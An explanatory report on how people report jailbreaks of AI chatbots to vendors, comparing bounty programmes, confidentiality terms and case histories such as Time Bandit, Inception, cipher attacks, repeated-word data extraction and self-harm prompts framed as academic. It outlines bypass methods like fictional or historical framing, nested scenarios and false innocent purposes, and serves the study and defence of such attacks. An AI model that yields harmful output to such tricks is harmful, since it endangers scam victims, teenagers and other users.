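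The two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or, notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, and the researchers published in November. Some other providers declined to act, and some never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text of varying length to the pieces so that their size revealed less. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the attack's accuracy score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though the researchers judged that it probably removed the practical risk for now.

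These repairs took two to four months, longer than a vendor should need to retrain a classifier. Unlike with a jailbreak fix, the vendor could name the cause, describe the change and measure its effect, and the repair didn't require refusing any honest requests. The vendors that acted also agreed with the researchers that nobody should be able to infer a conversation's topic from its traffic.

Even measuring the effect of a fix is harder for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because a model's answers are partly random. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each jailbreak prompt ten times and scored how harmful the answers were. Most prompts gave consistent results, but nearly one in five produced both the lowest and highest possible scores. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a fix works. Even after 100 refusals in a row, the jailbreak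 could plausibly still succeed about 3% of the time, and at that rate someone who tried 23 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The finder and vendor should agree on how many attempts count as a test, or one may declare a jailbreak fixed while the other still sees it working.

One wording can also affect many vendors. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods, one based on fictional scenarios, that worked on several companies' services. Software has shared flaws too, but companies that use the same faulty component can often install the same patch. Each AI vendor has its own training and filters, so a fix at one doesn't protect another's customers. If the finder publishes when the first vendor is ready, the rest are exposed, but the replies to Whisper Leak suggest that a finder who waits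 for every vendor might never publish.

Developers such as Meta have released the weights of some models, the numbers that make up a trained network, for anyone to download. The developer can't change the downloaded copies, put a filter in front of them or ban the people who run them. It can only train the next version differently. An embargo on a jailbreak for such a model therefore can't end with a fix to the copies already in use, but it could give companies that offer the model to customers time to add their own filters, if someone tells them about the jailbreak. People who run a private copy can skip the filters, and those with some technical skill can train the refusals away, so they need the jailbreak less than users of a hosted chatbot do.

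People also disagree about which answers count as failures. Security specialists would generally agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to read a company's database, but whether a model should explain how a piece of malware works depends on who is asking and why. In the alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model repaired insecure code after refusing to review it for weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the US government's report on it, said the model was working as intended for defenders. In an article quoted by Willison, she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, Anthropic had no flaw to fix, and an embargo to allow time for a fix would have served no purpose.

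In 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that people debating whether to publish AI research had borrowed their conclusions from computer security. Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, they wrote, but "this cannot be assumed for AI research". The balance depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would make the same discovery independently.

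A jailbreak for a hosted chatbot is closer to a software flaw than most AI research is, since one company controls the system and can change it. That makes an adequate defence more likely, but an embargo can still achieve less when users find the same bypass by accident every day.

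## Where can a finder report a jailbreak, and who will accept it?

Many AI vendors offer no way to report a jailbreak. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure rules of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the web, the company's site and the main bug bounty platforms, which manage rewards for people who report flaws. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. Another 21 gave an address or similar contact but had no formal process.

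Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Those rules mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, accepting reports of them in three cases (27%) and excluding them in eight. By contrast, they accepted AI flaws that cause a conventional security failure, such as access to another customer's data, in 29 of 32 mentions (91%).

Both percentages describe mentions in written rules and don't show how many reports vendors accept in practice. The jailbreak figure would rise from 27% to 36% if just one of the eight vendors changed its rules. Across the whole sample, only about 1% of companies stated publicly that they accept jailbreak reports. Some of the others might still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed flaws involving prompt injection even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

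In Piao and colleagues' survey, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding some AI flaws, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such flaws were hard to reproduce. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a sensible test for conventional flaws, which matter mostly because they let an attacker reach someone else's account or data. But someone who talks a chatbot into writing a scam letter can harm its recipient without breaking into any account, and the recipient may never have used the chatbot.

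Poor reproducibility is a weaker reason to exclude jailbreak reports, because a vendor can set a minimum success rate. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing or sending messages) if the attack works at least half the time.

### What the largest vendors accept

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Other developers offer at most a feedback button or a general contact address. The table lists the channels that accept jailbreak reports in some form.

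| Channel | What it takes | Who can submit | Pay for jailbreaks | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biological harm | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000, or less for partial success | Binding agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Mainly hijacked agents, leaked company information and account abuse | Researchers who apply | Only in exceptional cases | Not specified at launch |
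| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 | Binding agreement with no end date |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that assist cyberattacks | Anyone | None | No agreement, but finders coordinate publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model safety address | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None | Unclear |
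| Google's feedback buttons | Any objectionable answer | Any user | None | None |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Any problem with a model | Anyone | None offered | Not specified |

OpenAI has kept most jailbreaks out of its public bounties since 2023, when it sent them to a separate form because, as TechTarget reported, it did not regard them as discrete bugs that it could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty for AI problems that don't count as security flaws. This programme also excludes jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a clear, discrete fix. The finder of a simple bypass could try to use this exception, but would have to persuade OpenAI that such a fix exists, even though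 OpenAI originally excluded jailbreaks because it thought they couldn't be fixed this way.

The Bio Bounty Program has a much narrower target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the temporary contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

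OpenAI last raised its rewards in November 2026, for security flaws in its software. A finder can now earn up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. A simple bypass with moderate consequences normally earns nothing.

Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty, but in its May 2026 policy it gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. It promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, though it is unclear whether this covers emailed jailbreaks or only in-scope software flaws.

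The same policy asks finders not to tell third parties about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission, but lets them report similar flaws in other companies' services. A practical reading is that someone whose bypass works on both Claude and ChatGPT can tell OpenAI about ChatGPT without mentioning Claude. An older disclosure programme, which Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports on the same day, went further and asked finders to report separately to each affected AI company. That request suited simple bypasses, since many of them work on several vendors' models.

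Google's exclusion of jailbreaks is older than the reward programme it launched in October 2025. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered products without sufficient guardrails against malicious use, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and harmful answers that were already available online. Google was still willing to pay for other AI flaws. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products, according to SecurityWeek.

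Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Microsoft's position is less clear. It publishes a table for rating the severity of AI flaws, and Piao and colleagues count it among nine vendors that actively invite reports about AI. But that group also includes Google and Meta, so being in it doesn't establish that a vendor accepts jailbreaks.

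### Why Anthropic has two sets of rules

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks related to weapons and keeps them secret, but it doesn't pay for cyber jailbreaks, which finders may publish. The weapons bounty came first, in August 2024, when Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack an unreleased safety system and offered up to $15,000 for novel, universal jailbreaks. Anthropic announced the next round in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. That round raised the maximum to $25,000 and tested an updated version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

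The cyber programme followed the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 in 2026. When it made the model available again, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and published its draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. In their view, Anthropic suddenly had a strong reason to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and it has faced no similar pressure over weapons.

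The timing supports them, but the subject matter probably also mattered. Many cyber requests are useful to both attackers and defenders, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers block some legitimate security work as a precaution, so security professionals have their own reasons to study what the classifiers block. They are also used to publishing flaws after a fix, and the terms of the cyber programme resemble those Anthropic already offered for flaws in its software. Few people outside government and specialist laboratories could use details of a weapons jailbreak for defence.

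The ban may also exist because participants in the early weapons bounties were testing systems before release, and companies commonly ask outside testers to keep unreleased products secret. Neither explanation accounts for a ban that continues after Anthropic has released the system and fixed the jailbreak.

The cyber programme is also a limited route for reporting simple bypasses. It covers only one model, and Anthropic says its cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Someone who uses a false excuse to get Claude to write an ordinary scam message would probably have to report it to the general email address. Even a bypass within the programme's scope may get little attention, because the draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools.

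### Should a finder sign a confidentiality agreement?

There is a good case for secrecy until a vendor has fixed a dangerous jailbreak. Publishing a working universal jailbreak for weapons information gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it, and a secrecy agreement gives the vendor legal means to stop a participant from publishing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and also cite Anthropic's argument that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market. If vendors will only pay people who agree to secrecy, some secrecy may be worth accepting to keep jailbreaks off that market.

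However, the agreements restrict disclosure well beyond the time needed for a fix. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant can't publicly describe how OpenAI responded, for example whether it disputed the severity or took months to act.

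A vendor could reasonably argue that a fixed jailbreak is still sensitive, because altered versions may get past the fix and the original prompt may still work on other companies' models. That is a good reason to withhold the exact wording for longer, but not to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the vendor took to fix it. Attackers can do little with those facts, while customers and governments could use them to compare vendors.

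Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements protect vendors' reputations more than the public. The vendors decide how severe a submission is, often under rules they don't publish, and they advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. A participant who thinks a vendor has underrated a jailbreak can't make the case in public. Users of the forum Hacker News similarly objected that people who signed the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission.

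It is also unclear whether participants may warn other vendors. Vendors can share information themselves under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this agreement. Without that information, a participant has to trust the vendor that received the report to warn the others.

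There is less evidence that the agreements drive good testers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when payment isn't certain. One Hacker News user interested in biological risks wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments show that some capable people object, but not how many stay away. Vendors know how many applicants withdraw after seeing the terms and could publish the number.

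A confidentiality agreement protects less when a bypass is simple, because it binds only the finder and other users can still discover the bypass and post it. It restricts the finder about as much as it would for a bypass that is hard to find, and may prevent them from commenting on a trick that is already circulating. A finder who hopes to write about a bypass therefore has good reason to read the terms before submitting it to a private programme.

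### What an ordinary user can do

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a scam message, then writes it when the user adds a false but respectable reason. The user wants to report this to the company, but can't use the private programmes, because the user has no relevant experience to list on an application and the bypass doesn't involve weapons.

The easiest option is the thumbs-down button under the answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's version, which let them label an answer as offensive or unsafe, or as a harmful action. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to find out whether anyone acted on the report. They also had no place to explain how a jailbreak worked, so they judged the button unsuitable for reporting a detailed universal jailbreak.

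The rating button may suit a simple bypass somewhat better. If Google receives the conversation along with the rating, the user's last message contains the whole method, so a reviewer needs little explanation. The report could still get lost among complaints from people who merely disliked an answer. Few people who use a bypass on purpose will press the button, since they got what they wanted, so reports will come mainly from the minority who were testing the model or had second thoughts.

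Google also has a form for legal complaints. Users must explain why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google says that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action. The question is difficult to answer without legal training. It is also often the wrong question, because a model's answer can be harmful without breaking any law. For example, a scam message may be lawful until somebody sends it.

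At Anthropic and SpaceXAI, a user can email a general address and explain the method in full, but there is reason to doubt anyone will reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

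This is one report to one company, and xAI might have fixed the problem without saying so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of legal liability may discourage companies from answering, though an outsider couldn't tell that apart from understaffing. The report described about the worst answer a chatbot could give, and its author works professionally on AI safety, so a stranger reporting a scam message is unlikely to get more attention.

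Professionals can get a jailbreak report noticed by contacting people they know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave needed personal contacts on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings, but most users have no such contacts. Some users won't know which company to contact, because many businesses build their chatbots on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these businesses either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use. Until they do, a user who jailbreaks a shop's chatbot may report it to the shop, which can't retrain the model but might be able to add its own filter.

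### Selling a bypass to an outside buyer

A finder whom the vendors won't pay can try a third party. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in generative AI models. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* describes a bypass from this programme that sets a forbidden request in a fictional catastrophe. 0DIN tested it on seven models from five vendors by asking how to make an illegal drug. Scores ranged from 32 for GPT-4o to 86 for Grok 4, where a higher score apparently means a more successful bypass.

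The large bounties leave out this kind of finding. The bypass is written in plain language, affects several companies and produces an answer that is dangerous but far from catastrophic. 0DIN rated its severity as low but, on a separate scale for social impact, rated it a "Significant Risk". The two ratings are consistent if the first describes the technical flaw and the second describes what people could do with the answer. A vendor that looked only at the severity rating might give the report low priority.

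0DIN lists the bypass as disclosed on 13 March 2025, presumably to the vendors, and published it on 26 July, 135 days later. That is longer than the standard periods at CERT/CC, Project Zero or VulnCheck. The public page names the finder, the affected models and the general tactic. Paying customers can also get the full prompts, variants and signatures for detecting the attack.

The arrangement lets the finder receive a reward and public credit without persuading five companies separately. It also lets businesses that use these models test their own products with the real prompts. But every new customer is another organisation that could leak the prompts, and 0DIN has a commercial reason to keep them from everyone else. Withholding the prompts from the public also achieves little here, because the page's title already reveals much of the method.

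### The gap between rude language and weapons

OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks that don't qualify involve rudeness and easily found facts, while its largest jailbreak reward is for a prompt that defeats its safeguards against biological weapons. Jailbreaks that produce a persuasive scam message or instructions for making a common drug fall between the two. No vendor's paid programme is designed for these, but Anthropic accepts them at its general address and 0DIN may pay for them.

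The usual bounty rules also make it harder to get paid for reporting bypasses that are easy to find. Anthropic's 2024 programme required jailbreaks to be novel. In its software bounty, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and Google's earlier rules gave no reward for issues Google already knew about. Companies need such rules to avoid paying repeatedly for the same discovery. But the easier a bypass is to find, the more likely someone else has already reported it, so a finder who reports it properly may still earn nothing.

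Vendors have good reasons not to pay for every simple bypass. A fixed payment for each rewording would encourage people to generate thousands with a language model. Bounty programmes already receive poor automated reports, and Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written submissions that turn out to be false or purely theoretical. Reading reports also takes staff time, and a vendor may already be able to see the most popular bypasses in its own traffic.

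These reasons don't justify leaving the finder without a reply. A vendor could provide a short form that asks for the prompt, the model and the number of successful attempts, and automatically send back a reference number. Such a form would cost much less than a bounty and would make duplicate reports useful. If fifty unconnected people reported the same jailbreak in a week, the vendor would learn how easily users find it, which is hard to judge from one expert's report. A finder who learned of the other reports would also know that staying silent was unlikely to keep the jailbreak secret.

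## What happened when simple bypasses were reported privately?

Finders have reported simple bypasses privately since at least 2023, and a few left dated records. In most of these cases at least one vendor eventually replied, sometimes only after a journalist or coordinator stepped in. Outsiders could rarely confirm a fix before the bypass became public.

### Time Bandit

David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak called Time Bandit in November 2024 while studying how the model makes decisions. The user sets a conversation in a past period and moves in steps from history to a forbidden subject, which takes patience but no technical skill. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), one version worked even for users who had not logged in, so banning accounts could not have stopped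 it.

Kuszmar spent weeks trying to report the Time Bandit jailbreak, according to an article by the technology news site BleepingComputer, reposted as Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. He could not reach anyone at OpenAI and was only referred to Bugcrowd, the company that ran OpenAI's bug bounty. He thought the material was too sensitive to give to a third party. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from the bounty, so the report might well have been rejected anyway. Kuszmar also tried the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the US authorities he contacted showed no interest.

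In December, BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf and got no response either. It then sent him to CERT/CC, which notified OpenAI on 16 December. This time OpenAI answered, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. BleepingComputer also learned that OpenAI was still adding improvements but couldn't commit to a date for a full fix.

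CERT/CC published its note on 30 January 2025, 45 days after notifying OpenAI, and wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the flaw. SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reported that the jailbreak still worked that morning. ChatGPT deleted the user's message and warned that it broke the rules, but then answered it. CERT/CC had seen the same behaviour several times in a row in its own tests.

OpenAI evidently had a filter that recognised these messages as violations, but the filter didn't stop the answer. That looks more like an ordinary software fault than a weakness in the model's training, so six weeks seems a reasonable time to fix it. BleepingComputer acknowledged that OpenAI may have made other changes that the testers couldn't see. But the visible part of the mitigation made little difference to a user who wanted a forbidden answer.

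The private period may still have had some value. Kuszmar found Time Bandit by accident, and it needs several steps in the right order. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot seem to use something quicker. The security company Pillar Security, cited by SC Media, reported that simple single-step methods were the most popular and that an average attack took 42 seconds and five interactions. Over 45 days, fewer people would probably have found Time Bandit independently than would have tried a false excuse.

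The secrecy also left others uninformed. According to Digitpatrox, Kuszmar had limited success with the same method on Google's Gemini, yet CERT/CC lists only OpenAI as notified. Google may have heard some other way. If it didn't, it got its first warning on the day the method was made public.

### Inception and a second bypass

Kuszmar's next report, on a bypass called Inception, reached more companies. Inception places one fictional scenario inside another until the model answers as though it had no safeguards. Jacob Liddle reported another bypass, which begins by asking a model how it should not reply. Both bypasses worked on several vendors' models with almost the same wording. The CERT Coordination Center considered each low severity on its own, but thought that their reach across the industry made misuse more likely.

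It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published one note covering all of them on 25 April. The first five vendors had 50 days, Meta had 38 and X had 17. A single publication date is fairest to the public, but it gives the least time to the vendor notified last. Microsoft's Copilot is listed as an affected product, but Microsoft is not listed as a notified vendor.

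It is unclear which vendors responded. The CERT Coordination Center wrote in its note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But of the seven vendors listed in the note, only DeepSeek has a statement, and the other six are marked as not having sent one.

However, those entries don't reliably show which vendors stayed silent. OpenAI's entry in the Time Bandit note has the same line, although CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson higher on the page. Some vendors may have replied by email without filling in the official field. Most likely, several companies answered and changed something, and the public can't find out which ones.

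DeepSeek's statement is dated 27 March, three weeks after it was notified. The report it received apparently included what looked like the model's internal settings and hidden instructions. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It called the method "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The note's entry for DeepSeek lists it as "Not Affected" by one of the two flaws, but the main text names it among the vendors affected by both.

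DeepSeek therefore accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it was a vulnerability. Google and OpenAI take a similar view when they exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Recording that disagreement as "not affected" is misleading to someone trying to judge whether a chatbot is safe to use.

The note contains no test results from after the vendors' changes, so it can't show whether either bypass still worked on the day of publication. The CERT Coordination Center last revised it on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it.

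### "Resolved", then working again

By July 2026 Kuszmar was making a broader case to the public, even though CERT/CC had already given him a responsible route to publication. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described several weaknesses that affected nearly all major language models. In it, Kuszmar called for companies to slow deployment and be more open, and for large-scale safety research before society relies further on these systems.

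According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, the researcher behind the July article had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

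This account comes from the researcher through a secondary source and includes no success rate. It should carry some weight, though, because a single success shows that the prompt can still work. The researcher also used the original wording, which is the easiest for a vendor to block, and complained that even a basic blocklist would have caught it.

Anthropic may have had a good reason not to use a blocklist, since many novelists and teachers also begin by asking a model to imagine something. But that wouldn't justify telling a finder that the problem was resolved.

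Anthropic might have fixed Inception in 2025 and lost the fix when it trained a new model. It might also have blocked the prompts for a while, or used "resolved" only to mean that it had closed the report. Losing the fix would mean that Anthropic failed to retest old jailbreaks before a release. Such retesting is routine in software and should take little work here, since the company already had the prompts. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing what it changed and when.

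### Three vendors and a made-up code

Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University contacted three vendors in 2026 and recorded what each did. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), Rivasseau got Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 to answer harmful requests written in a made-up code. GPT-5.5 complied only when Rivasseau combined the code with a known jailbreak, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only slightly.

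This bypass takes more preparation than a false excuse, and most chatbot users would find it awkward, so it only just counts as trivially reproducible. It also works only if the model is good enough to follow the code, which means the weakness appeared as models improved. Older models such as GPT-4 produced gibberish.

| Vendor | How Rivasseau reported it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email to its user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, then emails to individual researchers | No meaningful feedback from the address; one researcher answered and offered to pass on a detailed report |
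| OpenAI | Content report form on 20 May | Replies within days, a request passed to the responsible teams, and thanks |
| Google | Gemini's built-in reporting tool, twice on 20 May, with screenshots | None |

OpenAI responded best, eighteen months after Kuszmar had failed to reach it. Its support staff accepted a full transcript of the jailbreak and an explanation of the research. This case shows that a public form can work when staff read the submissions, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI now answers everyone, and a university address may have helped.

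Anthropic's response matches the experience of Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who needed personal contacts to get attention. Rivasseau had to look up researchers' email addresses in Anthropic's published papers. A hobbyist might not think of that, and it also works poorly for the recipients, who have other work and may not know which team should get the report. Google's silence is unsurprising, since its reporting button gives the sender no way to follow up.

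Rivasseau initially held back the findings to give the companies time, and the paper has since come out. Its disclosure record contains no mention of a fix from any of the three. Rivasseau calls such findings complex to fix and notes that developers often don't communicate about them. A fix is hard partly because the English alphabet alone allows about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> such codes, far too many for a classifier to learn one by one. A vendor might do better by treating long exchanges in unreadable text as suspicious, since few honest users need them. Anthropic had marked Claude Sonnet 4 for retirement, which would remove the most vulnerable of the company's tested models without fixing the weakness.

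### Ninety days for a repeated word

An earlier case followed the usual software timetable closely. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that when a user asked ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, it sometimes printed passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 such passages for about $200, using a request that almost anyone could have typed. The request defeated the training that normally keeps a chatbot from reciting what it has memorised, though it was not strictly a jailbreak, since nobody asked for harmful help.

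The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published their paper 90 days later, on 28 November. Journalists at Engadget could still reproduce part of the result when the paper came out. In early December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning users that such requests might break its rules.

OpenAI could have added that warning in an afternoon. If it did nothing until the paper appeared, the 90-day embargo mostly delayed the news. It may equally have made quieter changes during the embargo that reduced the leak without ending it, and outsiders had little reason to test for those before publication. Nasr and colleagues distinguished between blocking this particular request, which is easy, and stopping a model from memorising private text, which is much harder. An embargo of ordinary length could only help with blocking the request.

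### Reports from inside Microsoft

Shane Jones was an engineering manager at Microsoft, so he had no trouble finding out whom to contact. In early December 2023 he told the company he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. About two weeks later he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model. He removed the letter after Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

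Jones wrote to members of Congress at the end of January 2024. OpenAI then told the news site GeekWire that it had investigated his report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Jones had not published the technique, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right. This is a drawback of keeping a disputed bypass private, because the finder can't support the accusation in public without revealing the method.

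In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. By then his main complaint was that Microsoft's Copilot Designer made violent and sexual images in response to fairly innocent prompts. CNBC saw similar results in its own tests. Within days it reported that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts, but that others still produced disturbing images.

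Users could generate those images without bypassing anything. Jones had been raising his concerns internally for three months, and the visible change came in the week of the press coverage. The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the private reports, although blocking a handful of prompts that a television network had just named is a minimal response.

### When the person at risk is the user

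In *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!* (2025), Schoene and Canca of Northeastern University tested how several popular chatbots responded to a user who mentioned self-harm. The chatbots tended to refuse at first, but some gave harmful information once the user presented the question as academic, a bypass that many people could find by accident.

The study's tests cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether any vendor later fixed the problem. The case for a long embargo is weaker here than for Time Bandit. The person most likely to be hurt is the one typing, and someone in distress may claim an academic interest out of embarrassment, without meaning to get around a safeguard. Keeping the framing secret does little for that person. An early warning that a chatbot's first refusal isn't reliable could help parents and schools, and they don't need the wording to act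 on it.

### Did the private period produce a fix?

| Case | Time between first report and publication | Reply | Evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit | 45 days after CERT/CC's notice | Yes, through CERT/CC | Partial; the jailbreak still worked on publication day |
| Inception and the second bypass | 17 to 50 days, depending on the vendor | DeepSeek, and apparently some others | Unnamed vendors changed their services; Inception reportedly worked on Claude in November 2026 |
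| Made-up code | Not stated | OpenAI, and one Anthropic researcher | None recorded |
| Repeated word | 90 days | Not described in the paper | Partly reproducible at publication; ChatGPT gave a warning soon afterwards |
| Jones's reports | About two weeks to the first open letter | Yes, but OpenAI disputed the bypass | Microsoft blocked some prompts after press coverage |

Finders clearly got replies more easily than fixes. None of the five cases includes a public test showing that the bypass had stopped working by the time it was made public. That is a demanding standard, and CERT/CC's statements that vendors had changed their services deserve some credit. But a finder shouldn't rely on such statements, because CERT/CC described the Time Bandit jailbreak as mitigated while reporters were still using it.

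Private reporting may have led to a fix in one case outside these five. SecurityWeek tried to repeat several bypasses of ChatGPT-4o that a researcher had disclosed through Mozilla's bounty programme, including one that used emojis. None of them worked, and SecurityWeek took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched them. That may be right, but SecurityWeek didn't report how many attempts it made.

The length of the private period doesn't explain much. OpenAI had twice as long to respond to the repeated-word bypass as to Time Bandit, and testers could get around its safeguards at the end of both periods. What vendors did with the time probably mattered more, but there is almost no public information about that. Finders can improve the record by saving the original prompts, running them a fixed number of times on the day of publication, and reporting how many attempts worked. This takes perhaps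 an hour and would have settled several of the doubts above.

These cases almost certainly make private reporting look worse than it is. Kuszmar went to CERT/CC only because reporting directly had failed, and the journalists who covered Time Bandit had helped with the failed attempts. A finder who emails a vendor, gets a prompt thank-you and sees the bypass stop working has little to write about. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidential bounties can't publish their results, so the public record includes nothing from the programmes with the best-paid testers and the most motivated vendors. Some of the jailbreaks found in those programmes may have been fixed within days.

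Some failed attempts to report a bypass are also missing from the record. Kuszmar persisted through an unhelpful referral, several government agencies and a news site's unanswered email, and said the strain made him physically ill. Most people who stumble on a bypass would have given up much earlier, leaving no record of what they found.

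## What happened when simple bypasses were published or held back?

Parents, customers and regulators usually learn about a bypass only when someone publishes something about it, which doesn't have to include the prompts. Since 2024, people who found bypasses have disclosed anything from every prompt to only the fact that they had found one.

### Fake Friend

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested how ChatGPT treats vulnerable teenagers. Researchers at the Center, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and used each to ask ChatGPT 20 questions about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they easily got a harmful answer by claiming an innocent purpose. In total, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 questions.

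The 53% figure reported in the news came from a second test, in which the researchers sent each of 60 questions 20 times through the interface that software developers use and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers to be harmful. This is weak evidence about the bypass, because only one of the questions came with an innocent purpose, so at least 618 of the harmful answers were given without one. The report gives no success rate for the false purposes. The researchers also counted as harmful any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and a few of the questions, such as one about foods that relieve stress, would be harmless if most people asked them.

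The Center published all 60 questions, the false purposes and extracts from the answers. It used them to argue that the failures were easy to reproduce, and that the law should require AI companies to publish risk assessments that independent experts can audit. It didn't explain why it published the full list, though the list lets others repeat the test.

OpenAI saw the report shortly before the news coverage. In an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline, the company said it was still working on how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations". OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. By then a family had sued the company over their son's suicide, so it is unclear how much the report contributed to the change.

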